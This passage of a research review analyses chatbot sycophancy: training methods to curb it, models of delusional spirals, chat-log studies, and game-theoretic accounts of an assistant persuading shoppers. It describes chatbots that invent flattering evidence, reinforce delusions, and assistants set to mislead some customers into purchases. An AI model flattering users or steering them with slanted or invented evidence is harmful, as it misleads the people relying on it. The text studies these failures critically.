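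| Training method | Needs correct answers | Change in how often pressure alters the answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | No | −19 |
| Information score only | No | +24 |
| Prediction score only | No | −14 |
| Robust truth serum | No | +11 |
| Peer truth serum | No | −15 |
| Reward for correct answers | Yes | −18 |
| Examples with correct answers | Yes | −23 |

The information score failed when used alone, as Mytsyk and colleagues had expected, because nothing kept the predictions accurate. Two other results are harder to reconcile with the theorem. The prediction score does not depend on the answer a response gives, but it reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full reward. The robust truth serum did not help, although it makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups, which the ordinary version does not guarantee. The peer truth serum has the weakest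 guarantee of the three but worked well. It rewards a response for matching another one, and the reward is larger if the model has rarely given that answer before.

Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the reduction in sycophancy comes from the extra reward for rare answers, since pressure from a user makes the user's answer common. They ran each version only once. On the same true/false questions, three of four other small models showed no significant improvement. The fourth improved under only one of two prompts, after the researchers had chosen by hand which stage of its training to keep.

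Training on examples with correct answers worked slightly better than the truth serum and took about one eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is therefore most useful when correct answers are scarce but the model can still choose from a short list, so its responses can be counted. The personal conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments have neither correct answers nor a short list of responses. A developer who made a chatbot less agreeable about such conflicts would also have to accept lower user ratings.

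## How repeated agreement moves a user's beliefs

Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer that they were right after eight rounds with a sycophantic chatbot. Some people talk to a chatbot for weeks, and the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations left users highly confident of outlandish beliefs. In one case, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to think he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether a chatbot's agreement could lead even a user who reasons perfectly to become confident of such beliefs.

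### One turn of the conversation

The model has one fact with two possible values. In their example, vaccines are either safe or dangerous, and in reality they are safe. Each turn has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with probability 60 per cent, and otherwise says they are safe.
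2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as two of the day's headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each headline is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5. If they were dangerous, these figures would be reversed.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. With probability π it replies sycophantically, which means reporting whatever most raises her belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the headline. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
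4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule and starts the next turn from there.

The chatbot does not know whether vaccines are safe and has no plan to persuade the user of anything. It responds only to her latest statement.

In the first version of the model, the user is naive and thinks every reply is impartial. An alarming headline is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each one she reads multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. Each reassuring headline divides those odds by 1.5.

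### The first two turns

Suppose the user starts out 50 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous and tells the chatbot she has doubts about the flu shot. Suppose also that both headlines happen to be reassuring. An impartial chatbot reports one of them, which lowers her belief to 40 per cent, while a sycophantic chatbot invents an alarming headline, which raises it to 60 per cent.

She is now more likely to voice the doubt again. If she does, a second alarming headline raises her odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. If she says instead that vaccines are safe, the sycophantic chatbot gives her a reassuring headline, which returns her to 50 per cent. Once she has read twelve more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, she is over 99 per cent sure of something false, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

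They also consider a chatbot that can choose among true headlines but can't invent one. In the first turn above, it would have had to reassure her, because neither headline was alarming. Usually it could show her an alarming one, because the chance that at least one of two headlines is alarming is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent.

| Type of reply | Chance of an alarming headline if she says "dangerous" | Chance if she says "safe" |
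|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, may invent | 100% | 0% |
| Sycophantic, truths only | 64% | 16% |

On the first turn, the user is equally likely to voice either opinion, so a truthful sycophant reports alarming headlines 40 per cent of the time overall, as an impartial chatbot does. The two chatbots differ on the second turn, when the sycophant's replies start to depend on what she learned on the first. After two turns, a chatbot that is always sycophantic but truthful has pushed users' beliefs further apart in both directions. With this chatbot, 17.9 per cent of users are 69 per cent sure of the danger, compared with 16 per cent of users under impartial replies, and 38.9 per cent of users have fallen to 31 per cent sure, compared with 36 per cent of users under impartial replies.

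### How often false certainty arises

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 turns for each of eleven values of π. With an impartial chatbot, naive users almost never spiralled. The rate of spiralling rose with π and was significantly higher even at π = 0.1. It reached 50 per cent at π = 1, where the replies no longer depend on the facts and half of the users end up certain of each answer. A chatbot that invented headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer. Restricting a sycophantic chatbot to truths lowered the rate, but from π = 0.1 it was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

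A naive user's belief depends only on how many more alarming headlines than reassuring ones she has read, so the chance that she ever becomes 99 per cent sure of the danger can be calculated exactly. With no limit on the number of turns, it is:

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot may invent | Truths only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

A limit of 100 turns lowers some of these figures, especially for the truthful chatbot, which works more slowly.

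The user's confidence in the danger also has a tipping point, above which she sees more alarming headlines than reassuring ones on average. When 60 per cent of replies are sycophantic, the tipping point is 57 per cent if the chatbot may invent headlines and 85 per cent if it may report only true ones. Below the tipping point, the evidence still tends to correct her, but a few alarming headlines can by chance raise her confidence above it.

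In this model, π is constant. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction, and this speeds up the spiral. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds the user's liking for flattery and also finds a critical threshold, with two stable outcomes, one of them delusional.

### Why an ideal Bayesian can still be misled

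The naive user does her arithmetic correctly but, unlike a receiver in equilibrium, is wrong about the rule the sender follows. Her messages influence the replies she reads, so more conversation does not correct the error. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites a similar economic model from 2018, in which an overconfident person's own actions generate data that reinforce the person's false beliefs.

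Chandra and colleagues then model a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how it chooses sycophantic replies, but doesn't know π, how often it gives them. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and updates her beliefs about π and vaccines together.

If she knew that π was 1, she would be safe. She would ignore a chatbot that invents headlines, but she could still learn something from a truthful one. If she voiced a doubt when her belief in the danger was 50 per cent, an alarming headline would raise that belief only to 57 per cent. A reassuring headline would lower it to 31 per cent, because the chatbot would have reported an alarming one if it had found one.

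But she does not know π, so a run of agreement could mean either that the chatbot is flattering her or that she is right. In the simulations, informed users spiralled far less often than naive ones, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. The rate fell from π = 0.6 upwards, because a chatbot that invents headlines so often is easier to recognise as a sycophant. A truthful sycophant misled informed users more often than one that invented headlines. Chandra and colleagues think the truthful sycophant's bias is harder to detect, which fits the first table, since even at π = 1 it contradicts 36 per cent of her doubts.

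Bayes' rule limits how large this effect can be. Suppose that vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that chatbots are as varied as she expects. Then vaccines are safe in at most one in a hundred of the conversations that leave her 99 per cent sure they are dangerous. So when vaccines are safe, she becomes this sure of the danger at most 1/99 of the time, or about 1 per cent, averaged over all values of π. The rate can be above this limit at some values only if it is below it at others. The simulated rates for informed users, around 1.5 per cent or less, are consistent with this.

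The paper's title is therefore accurate but easy to misread. An ideal Bayesian is in serious danger only if she has a false belief about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people. That is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but the simulated rates can't be used to estimate how many people are at risk, because the prior, the threshold and the strength of the evidence are all arbitrary.

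Real users who have been warned will also do worse than the informed user, who knows every strategy the chatbot might follow. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Chandra and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot looks for the most flattering evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies a milder sycophant, which gives the user the kind of evidence she would expect to see if her hypothesis were true. If she states hypothesis h*, the chatbot draws its data from p(d | h*) instead of from the world. She updates her beliefs as if the data were independent evidence, but the reasoning is circular because the data came from her own hypothesis.

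On average, her belief does not move. Suppose she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous and states an opinion at random as before. The next headline is alarming with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. An alarming headline raises her belief to 69 per cent, and one that is not alarming lowers it to 50 per cent. The average, weighted by the probability of each headline, is 60 per cent. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief stays the same for any set of hypotheses.

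Individual users still become more certain, and if the chatbot keeps responding this way, each user's belief eventually approaches 0 or 100 per cent. Because the average belief cannot change, 60 per cent of users who start at 60 per cent end up certain of the danger. This happens whether or not the danger is real, because the conversation adds no information about it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The instructions to the model varied:

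| How the model chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In the first three conditions, every sequence also had to fit the true rule, so a model that confirmed guesses was sycophantic but truthful. A participant who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. A sequence like 2-8-14 would have shown that the guess was too narrow.

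The confidence results are strong, but the discovery results are mixed. The difference between sequences that confirmed guesses and sequences that contradicted them was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The large gap between random sequences and the uninstructed model was significant, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. More people also dropped out before giving a final rating when the sequences were random (16.1 per cent) than when they confirmed the guess (1.8 per cent).

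The results also don't prove that the uninstructed model was responding to people's guesses. A model that always offered tidy sequences such as 8-10-12 might have done just as much harm without any sycophancy. Comparing the model's sequences after different guesses would help settle this.

### Evidence from real conversations

Experimenters cannot ethically try to induce delusions, so Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages in chat logs donated by 19 people. A language model labelled 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of later ones.

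Chatbots and users seemed to influence each other. A statistical model in which chatbots affected users fitted the logs significantly better than one in which chatbots only echoed users. Users affected chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots affected users less strongly but for longer. On average, the largest influence was that of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues' model leaves this out, because their chatbot responds only to the user's latest statement. A real chatbot may continue a delusional theme after the user has begun to doubt it.

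This evidence shows that certain messages tended to follow others, but something else could have caused both. Many of the participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so we can't generalize from the logs to typical users. Human raters also agreed only moderately on what counted as a delusion.

The right value of π is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues give a range of 50 to 70 per cent for frontier models, citing a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths cite the same study as finding that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. Models also differ. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants who read test conversations described GPT-4o as reinforcing delusions and claiming to be conscious, and GPT-5 as calming the user down.

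### A remedy that restores earlier beliefs

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, accept Chandra and colleagues' account of spirals but argue that the underlying problem is strategic. Two users might each tell a chatbot "I think my neighbor is watching me". The first, a *growth-seeker*, wants to find out whether it is true, while the second, a *validation-seeker*, wants to hear that it is. Their messages are identical, so a sycophantic chatbot gives both the same encouragement. Beaumaster and Schrater call this a pooling equilibrium of a Crawford-Sobel game.

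One proposed remedy is to add *friction* when a user's confidence is rising and her uncertainty is shrinking. Friction moves her belief 30 per cent of the way back to 50 per cent, so a growth-seeker who is 90 per cent sure drops to 78 per cent. A validation-seeker resists 60 per cent of the correction and drops only to about 85 per cent. *Belief versioning* also saves a copy of the user's belief whenever it is stable and not too certain, and restores the last saved copy if she repeatedly resists friction.

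The simulations ran for 50 turns with a chatbot that was sycophantic 90 per cent of the time. A simulated user counted as spiralling if they became more than 90 per cent sure that the suspicion was true.

| Method | Users who spiralled | Average final belief |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 53.6% | 0.54 |
| Friction when a spiral seems to begin | 16.6% | 0.40 |
| Belief versioning | 9.0% | 0.32 |
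| Continuous friction | 0% | 0.50 |

Beaumaster and Schrater reject continuous friction because it prevents spirals by preventing learning. They require the average final belief to lie outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55. The simulation without any intervention should also fail this test, but they mark it as passing. An average near 0.5 can mean that no users learned anything, or that half became certain of one answer and half became certain of the other.

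A more basic difficulty is that the system changes the simulated user's belief directly, whereas a real chatbot can remind a user of an earlier belief but cannot make her hold it again. Beaumaster and Schrater also tested the method with GPT-4o in place of the simulated chatbot, but the user was still a simulation whose belief the system could reset.

In that test, they prompted GPT-4o to be highly sycophantic, and about four in ten of its replies neither confirmed nor denied the suspicion. When they counted those replies as confirmation, belief versioning reduced spirals from 100 to 16.5 per cent, and friction alone reduced them to 47 per cent. When they counted them as evidence against the suspicion, spirals fell from 55.8 to 37 per cent with versioning and to zero with friction alone. Which method works better therefore depends on how one counts the ambiguous replies. Without the sycophantic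 prompt, there were almost no spirals to prevent.

### Is it a Crawford-Sobel game?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender is the adviser. In Beaumaster and Schrater's account, the hidden information is the user's type, so the user is the sender and the chatbot is the receiver. That could still be a cheap-talk game, since it costs a user nothing to say what she wants from a chatbot. But it would be a different game from the one in which the chatbot reports evidence, and the two need separate analyses.

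Beaumaster and Schrater do not solve for an equilibrium either. In their proof, the chatbot's payoff depends on the opinion the user states and not on her type, so both types get the same reply. This would be true even if the chatbot knew her type, so the result does not depend on the conversation being cheap talk.

The proof's further claim that pooling is the only equilibrium is wrong if users can add a few words. Suppose growth-seekers add "tell me if I'm wrong" and validation-seekers do not. The chatbot ignores the addition and treats both types alike, so neither has a reason to change what it says. This is also an equilibrium, and in it the messages reveal the user's type.

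If the chatbot's payoff did depend on the user's type, cheap talk might work well. Suppose the chatbot earns 1 for satisfying the user, where growth-seekers want balanced evidence and validation-seekers want agreement. Both types of user then gain by saying what they want, and the chatbot gains by providing it, so honesty is an equilibrium, as under the laptop seller's satisfaction contract. Validation-seekers would still get harmful advice, but the chatbot could identify them from their messages.

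The claim that friction separates the types has a better basis in theory, because friction is a costly signal, like education in Spence's model. It works only if friction costs validation-seekers more than growth-seekers, and Beaumaster and Schrater assume costs of 0.8 and 0.2 per unit of friction respectively. They report that a cost ratio of 1.86, which they derive from research on confirmation bias, still reduces spirals to 12.3 per cent, but that the separation fails at a ratio of 1.2. Even with the original costs, the system identified a user's type correctly only 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

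They present the difference in spiral rates, 0.8 per cent for growth-seekers and 38.7 per cent for validation-seekers, as support for the game-theoretic account. But the simulation makes validation-seekers resist correction, so it could hardly have shown anything else. The size of the gap depends on how much resistance it assumes:

| Share of the correction that validation-seekers resist | Validation-seekers who spiral | Growth-seekers who spiral |
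|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 5.8% |
| 60% | 38.7% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 74.1% | 0.2% |

The last column is puzzling, because the equation for growth-seekers does not contain the resistance parameter. Nothing in the model explains why their rate should fall from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent when validation-seekers become slightly more stubborn.

A chatbot may not need information about which type of user it is talking to. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot that picks facts impartially treats both types the same, and almost nobody spirals. The problem is commercial, because users who want validation may prefer a chatbot that provides it.

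## When the sender's policy is fixed in advance

The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model follows one rule for the whole conversation. Similarly, a real chatbot answers every user by the same rule until somebody changes its weights or instructions. If this counts as commitment, Bayesian persuasion describes chatbots better than cheap talk does, and its predictions are quite different.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model's policy counts as fixed in advance. Hasani Balyani and colleagues reject the persuasion model because a language model writes its advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. Pahuja and colleagues accept the persuasion model because, in their setup, the developer fixes during training how often a support chatbot raises false alarms. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment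 Guarantees*, also have an AI commit to a rule before the user acts, but they don't argue for this assumption. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) makes the same assumption in its benchmark of models' persuasive skill.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) break commitment into three parts in *Information Bargaining*. The sender chooses its rule before the game starts, tells the receiver honestly what the rule is, and then follows it. A deployed model does well on the first and third parts, arguably better than a human adviser, but its users rarely know the rule.

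### Sixty sales from thirty good matches

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) introduces its model with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Its numbers also fit the laptop shop. Suppose the laptop suits 30 per cent of the users who ask about it, and the assistant earns 1 from every sale under the commission contract. As before, the user gains 1 from a laptop that suits her, loses 1 from one that does not, and gets 0 if she leaves, so with cheap talk she always leaves.

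Now suppose the retailer can fix the assistant's rule in advance and the user knows the rule. The most profitable rule is:

- if the laptop suits the user, always write "it suits you";
- if it does not, write "it suits you" with probability 3/7 and "it does not suit you" otherwise.

Of 100 users, 30 read the recommendation when it is true, and 3/7 of the other 70, which is another 30, read it when it is false. The recommendation is therefore right half of the time, which is just enough to make a user buy. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. A retailer that did not want to rely on this could mislead 29 users instead of 30.)

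| Assistant's rule | Laptops sold per 100 users | Right decisions per 100 users | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no information | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Tells the truth | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Best rule for the retailer | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| Recommends to everyone, and they believe it | 100 | 30 | −0.40 |

Under the rule that is best for the retailer, the user is no better off than if the shop had no assistant, even though she knows exactly how the assistant misleads her and reasons perfectly.

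Kamenica and Gentzkow find such rules by working with beliefs instead of messages. Bayes' rule requires the user's posteriors to average out to her prior, and they prove that a committed sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that meets this requirement. Here 60 per cent of users end up at a belief of 0.5 and 40 per cent at 0, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. For a prior p of up to one half, the same method sells to a share 2p of users. Above one half, everyone buys anyway. In the earlier example with a prior of 40 per cent, commitment would raise sales from zero to 80 per 100 users.

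Two features of this rule hold much more widely. First, a receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain that it is the right one, so every customer whom the laptop would suit buys it. Second, a receiver who remains uncertain is indifferent between two actions. If she strictly preferred to buy, the retailer could mislead a few more people and she would still buy. This indifference is why the user gains nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point about a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them, because his frankness makes the rest more willing to buy.

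An indifferent user benefits from any further information. Suppose each user can also ask a friend who is right 60 per cent of the time. Without the assistant, the friend's opinion would not change her decision, because even a favourable one raises her belief only to 39 per cent. But after a recommendation that is right half of the time, an unfavourable opinion from the friend stops her buying. The retailer then does best by misleading only 20 of the 70 users. This makes the recommendation right 60 per cent of the time, so users follow it whatever the friend says. The retailer sells 50 laptops, and the user's average gain rises from zero to 0.10.

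Commitment also gets rid of babbling, because the sender's choice of rule gives the messages their meaning. No other form of communication, including cheap talk, can give a sender a higher payoff when the receiver understands the sender's rule and reasons by Bayes' theorem. So if a shop like this one sold more than 60 laptops per 100 users, or left its users worse off than they would have been without the assistant, those users must have been mistaken about the assistant or reasoned badly.

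### Why the other game rewards honesty

With Crawford and Sobel's payoffs, the retailer does best by having the assistant tell the truth. Whenever the user knows the assistant's rule, the assistant's average loss equals hers plus b², so the rule that minimizes her loss also minimizes the assistant's. At b = 0.12, the assistant's average loss under full honesty is less than a third of its loss in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

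In both games, the user's beliefs must average out to her prior, so in Crawford and Sobel's game the average purchase is 0.5 under every rule. The assistant would like everyone to buy 0.12 more than they need, but no rule that users understand can achieve this. A rule can only affect how closely purchases follow needs, and both parties want them to follow closely.

Under the commission contract, the retailer's payoff depends only on whether the user's belief that the laptop suits her reaches one half. If she is 30 per cent sure, she leaves, just as she would if she were certain it was wrong for her, but if she is 50 per cent sure, she buys, just as she would if she were certain it was right. The retailer therefore gains nothing by making buyers more certain than that, and it can mix some unsuitable cases in with the suitable ones without losing sales. In general, a committed sender reveals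 everything if its payoff is a convex function of the receiver's beliefs and nothing if it is concave. The commission payoff is neither, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of one half, and the retailer's best rule reveals some information but not all.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist shows that squared losses alone do not make honesty optimal. In the laptop shop, suppose the assistant wants a user who needs θ to buy

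αθ + (1 − α)ω*,

where ω* is a machine more powerful than any in the shop and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much her need matters to the retailer. Apart from terms that average out the same under every rule, the assistant's payoff when she buys x is (2α − 1)x². This is convex if α is above one half, so the assistant reveals everything, and concave if α is below one half, so it reveals nothing.

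If ω* = 1.2 and needs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, an assistant with α = 0.75 wants users who need 0.2 and 0.8 to buy 0.45 and 0.90. It loses 0.036 on average if it is honest and 0.078 if it is silent. With α = 0.25, it wants them to buy 0.95 and 1.10, and it loses 0.32 on average if honest and 0.28 if silent. The value of ω* doesn't affect whether honesty or silence is better for the assistant. A retailer can want users to buy far more powerful products than they need and still prefer honesty, provided that its ideal purchase rises steeply enough with their need. With Crawford and Sobel's constant bias, the ideal purchase rises one for one with the need, which corresponds to α = 1.

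Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if slanted studies would not benefit an industry when politicians are rational, an industry that funds them may be targeting people who are not fully rational, or may be unable to commit to leaving the results alone. Its payoffs may also differ from those in their example. Similarly, if a retailer with payoffs like those in Crawford and Sobel's model sets up an assistant that exaggerates every need, it probably expects some users to take the advice literally.

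### A fixed rule that users cannot see

Suppose the retailer fixes the assistant's rule for a year but users can't see it. Their response to "it suits you" then depends on the rule they imagine, so it doesn't change if the retailer picks a different one. Given that response, the rule that sells most over the year also sells most in each state, so the retailer chooses the same messages as a salesman deciding on the spot would. If users buy whenever the assistant recommends the laptop, the retailer's best rule is to recommend it to everybody, and users who foresee this won't buy it.

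A fixed policy that nobody can observe therefore leads back to cheap talk. This supports Hasani Balyani and colleagues' choice of model. They give two reasons for it, that outsiders cannot verify the assistant's policy and that the assistant writes after seeing the input, but only the first supports the choice. The second is not decisive, because Kamenica and Gentzkow count a school with a coarse grading policy and an agency that rates hospitals as committed senders, although both learn everything before they report.

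In most cases where Kamenica and Gentzkow find commitment plausible, someone can see the rule or punish the sender for breaking it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients. A software company that offers a free trial lets customers see the evidence for themselves.

Published rules of behaviour give chatbot users something comparable, but much weaker. One example is Anthropic's statement that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. If a company keeps such a promise, users who believe it can rely on the answers in that respect. But a published rule describes what the developer intends, and training may not fully achieve it. Such rules also give little information about how often a chatbot behaves in a particular way. A user of the laptop assistant would need to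 know that it misleads three in seven of the people the laptop does not suit, and no retailer is likely to publish that.

The developer's rules may also leave room for the retailer's own instructions, which the user usually doesn't see. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's hidden instructions changed their views about half as much as those who did not. Those who hadn't read them evidently had not worked out the policy on their own. The policy was fixed but unknown to them, and a sender in that position has no reason to limit its attempts to persuade.

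Researchers who apply Bayesian persuasion to language models need a way to tell the receiver the sender's rule. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) writes it into the receiver's prompt, which is easy when the receiver is another language model. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) argues that this kind of prior commitment does not suit open-ended conversation, and has the persuader explain its rule in the conversation itself. The receiver then knows the stated rule, but the explanation is itself cheap talk, so a laptop assistant could claim to mislead three in seven of these users while misleading all of them.

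Silent updates weaken even a rule that users once knew. Suppose users think there is a 20 per cent chance that the retailer has dropped its announced rule and now recommends the laptop to everyone. A retailer that still follows its rule can then mislead only 2/7 of the users the laptop does not suit, and it sells 50 laptops per 100 users instead of 60, while a retailer that has switched sells 100. If users put the chance of a switch above 3/7, nobody buys, even if the announced rule is complete honesty. An honest retailer therefore has reason to want updates to be public.

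Outsiders could also test the assistant more easily than a salesman, because they can try hundreds of invented customers on the same model. But they would need to check about 400 recommendations for the gap between 50 and 45 per cent accuracy to reach two standard errors. That drop in accuracy would raise sales from 60 to 67 if users kept buying. Testers would also have to start the count again after each model update.

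Users who know the rule don't have to accept it. Lin and colleagues compare persuasion to an ultimatum, in which the sender proposes a rule and the receiver can refuse it by ignoring the sender's messages. They argue that in long relationships, most of the sender's power comes from proposing first. For example, a consumer organisation might announce that its members will follow the assistant's recommendations only if at least 75 per cent of them are right. The retailer would then do best to mislead 10 users in 100 instead of 30. It would sell 40 laptops, and users would gain 0.20 on average. A single shopper can't bargain this way, because the retailer won't change the assistant's rule for her.

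### How much one committed assistant can leave the user

When the question concerns a single laptop, the retailer's best rule gives the user nothing. Yachbes and Tardos ask how much this changes when the user has many facts to learn. In their model, the state is a list of n yes-or-no facts. The user guesses each one and scores a point when correct. The AI knows all the facts and scores a point whenever the user guesses "yes", whether or not that is true. In the shop, the facts might be whether each of six accessories suits the user, and the assistant would be paid for each one she buys.

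Let R<sub>0</sub> be the number she expects to get right from her prior alone. Let R<sub>max</sub> be the most she can expect under any rule that is best for the AI. If several rules are equally good for the AI, this assumes that it picks the one she likes best. The theorem is that

R<sub>max</sub> ≤ (n + R<sub>0</sub>)/2.

The assistant can therefore close at most half of the gap between the user's unaided score and a perfect one. Since she can always get at least half of the facts right by guessing, R<sub>max</sub> is never more than 1.5 times R<sub>0</sub>.

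The proof adds the assistant's score to the user's. When the assistant sells her an accessory that does not suit her, it gains a point and she loses one, so the total is at most n plus the expected number of accessories that suit her. Therefore, the more points the assistant can guarantee itself, the fewer she can get.

Yachbes and Tardos construct a simple rule to show that the assistant can earn a lot. The assistant invents a second customer at random from the same population and shows the user both sets of needs, without saying which is hers. Each set is equally likely to be hers, so she is willing to buy anything that appears in at least one of them. The assistant's best rule must earn at least as much as this one, which limits the user's score.

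This is an upper limit on what she can gain, despite the word "guarantees" in the paper's title. She is guaranteed only R<sub>0</sub>, which she can get by ignoring the assistant. If the facts are independent, she gains nothing, because the assistant can treat each accessory like the laptop and bring her to exactly one half on every one it wants to sell. If the facts are nearly independent, meaning that every combination is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence, she gains at most ηn. For six facts and η = 0.1, that is 0.6 of a correct guess.

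She gains more when the facts are strongly related, because a message about one accessory also reveals something about others, and the assistant cannot keep every belief at one half. In Yachbes and Tardos's example with six facts, her score rises 26 per cent, from 3.1 to 3.9, while the assistant sells five of the six accessories on average. The theorem allows a score of up to 4.55. Nobody knows yet whether the true limit on the ratio is nearer 1.26 or 1.5.

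All of this assumes that the user knows the assistant's rule and that there is only one assistant. Several committed assistants with different aims may reveal much more than one would.

### Committing to payments instead of words

Retailers already make promises that customers can see and enforce, such as refunds. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies games in which the parties commit to payments before the sender learns the state but choose their words freely afterwards. The payments depend on the receiver's action and on the state, so someone has to verify the state later. The paper's first example is a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective, though the paper is not about language models.

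In the laptop shop, suppose the retailer promises that, whenever a laptop does not suit its buyer, it will refund her 0.5 and give another 0.6 to charity. An unsuitable sale then costs the retailer more than its commission, so it wants the assistant to be honest. The user would still lose 0.5 on such a laptop, so she leaves when the assistant advises against it. Users can believe "it suits you", 30 in 100 buy, and the retailer never has to pay. This does the same work as the satisfaction contract, but the retailer makes the promise directly to the user. (A refund alone would not work with these payoffs. If it were large enough to outweigh the commission, it would also more than cover the user's loss, and she would buy whatever the assistant wrote.)

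The retailer can do better for itself with a less generous promise. Geffner proves that, if the sender can commit to a private lottery over payments, it can earn exactly what it would earn under Bayesian persuasion. In the shop, the retailer announces that for each user it will draw one of two contracts:

- with probability 4/7, it pays a large fine to a third party if she buys a laptop that does not suit her;
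- with probability 3/7, it pays nothing.

The assistant sees which contract applies before it writes, but the user does not. The assistant tells the truth when the fine is in force and recommends the laptop to everyone when it isn't. Across both contracts, a recommendation is right half of the time, as under Kamenica and Gentzkow's rule, so 60 users in 100 buy and they gain nothing on average. The retailer never pays the fine, because the assistant avoids every sale that would trigger it. The scheme depends on secrecy, because users who could see which contract applied would ignore the assistant whenever there was no fine, and sales would fall to about 17 in 100.

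Geffner's result shows that the persuasion model can apply even when the sender cannot commit to what it will say, as long as payments are enforceable. This holds at least in the equilibrium that is best for the sender. Payments can also replace advice altogether. With a discount of 0.40, the laptop would be worth buying on the user's prior alone, so everyone would buy and the retailer would keep 0.60 per user, the same as it earns under the best persuasion rule.

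The receiver can also make promises. In another of Geffner's examples, a customer offers a technician a tip for a successful repair, which gives him less reason to sell her a new appliance. When both sides can commit, the order matters. In one game, every equilibrium without payments gives the two parties a total payoff of 6. The total can fall to 5 if both commit at once and to 2 if the receiver commits first, but it never falls below 6 if the sender commits first. More generally, when the sender goes first, the total is at least what the best single action would produce, but the best use of the information may be ruled out. The best outcome is always possible when the receiver goes first, though it isn't guaranteed.

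A promise of this kind affects the retailer's income, not the model's, so it improves the advice only if the retailer adjusts the assistant's instructions or training accordingly. The promise gives the retailer a reason to do so, and a user who knows about the promise can infer this without seeing the instructions. But she needs some way to prove that the laptop did not suit her. She can show that a battery lasts two hours instead of ten, but it is much harder to prove that advice about a quarrel with her sister was bad.

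## Several advisers with different biases

A user who cannot check one assistant's advice can ask another. How much this helps depends on whether the two are biased in the same direction.

### Two assistants and one number

In the uniform-quadratic model, suppose two assistants both know how powerful a laptop the user needs, and each wants her to buy 0.12 more than that. She asks them separately and buys the lower of their two numbers. If both write the truth, neither can raise her purchase by changing its own number, and writing a lower one would move her purchase further from what the assistant wants. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, whereas with only one assistant she could learn no more than whether her need was above or below 0.26.

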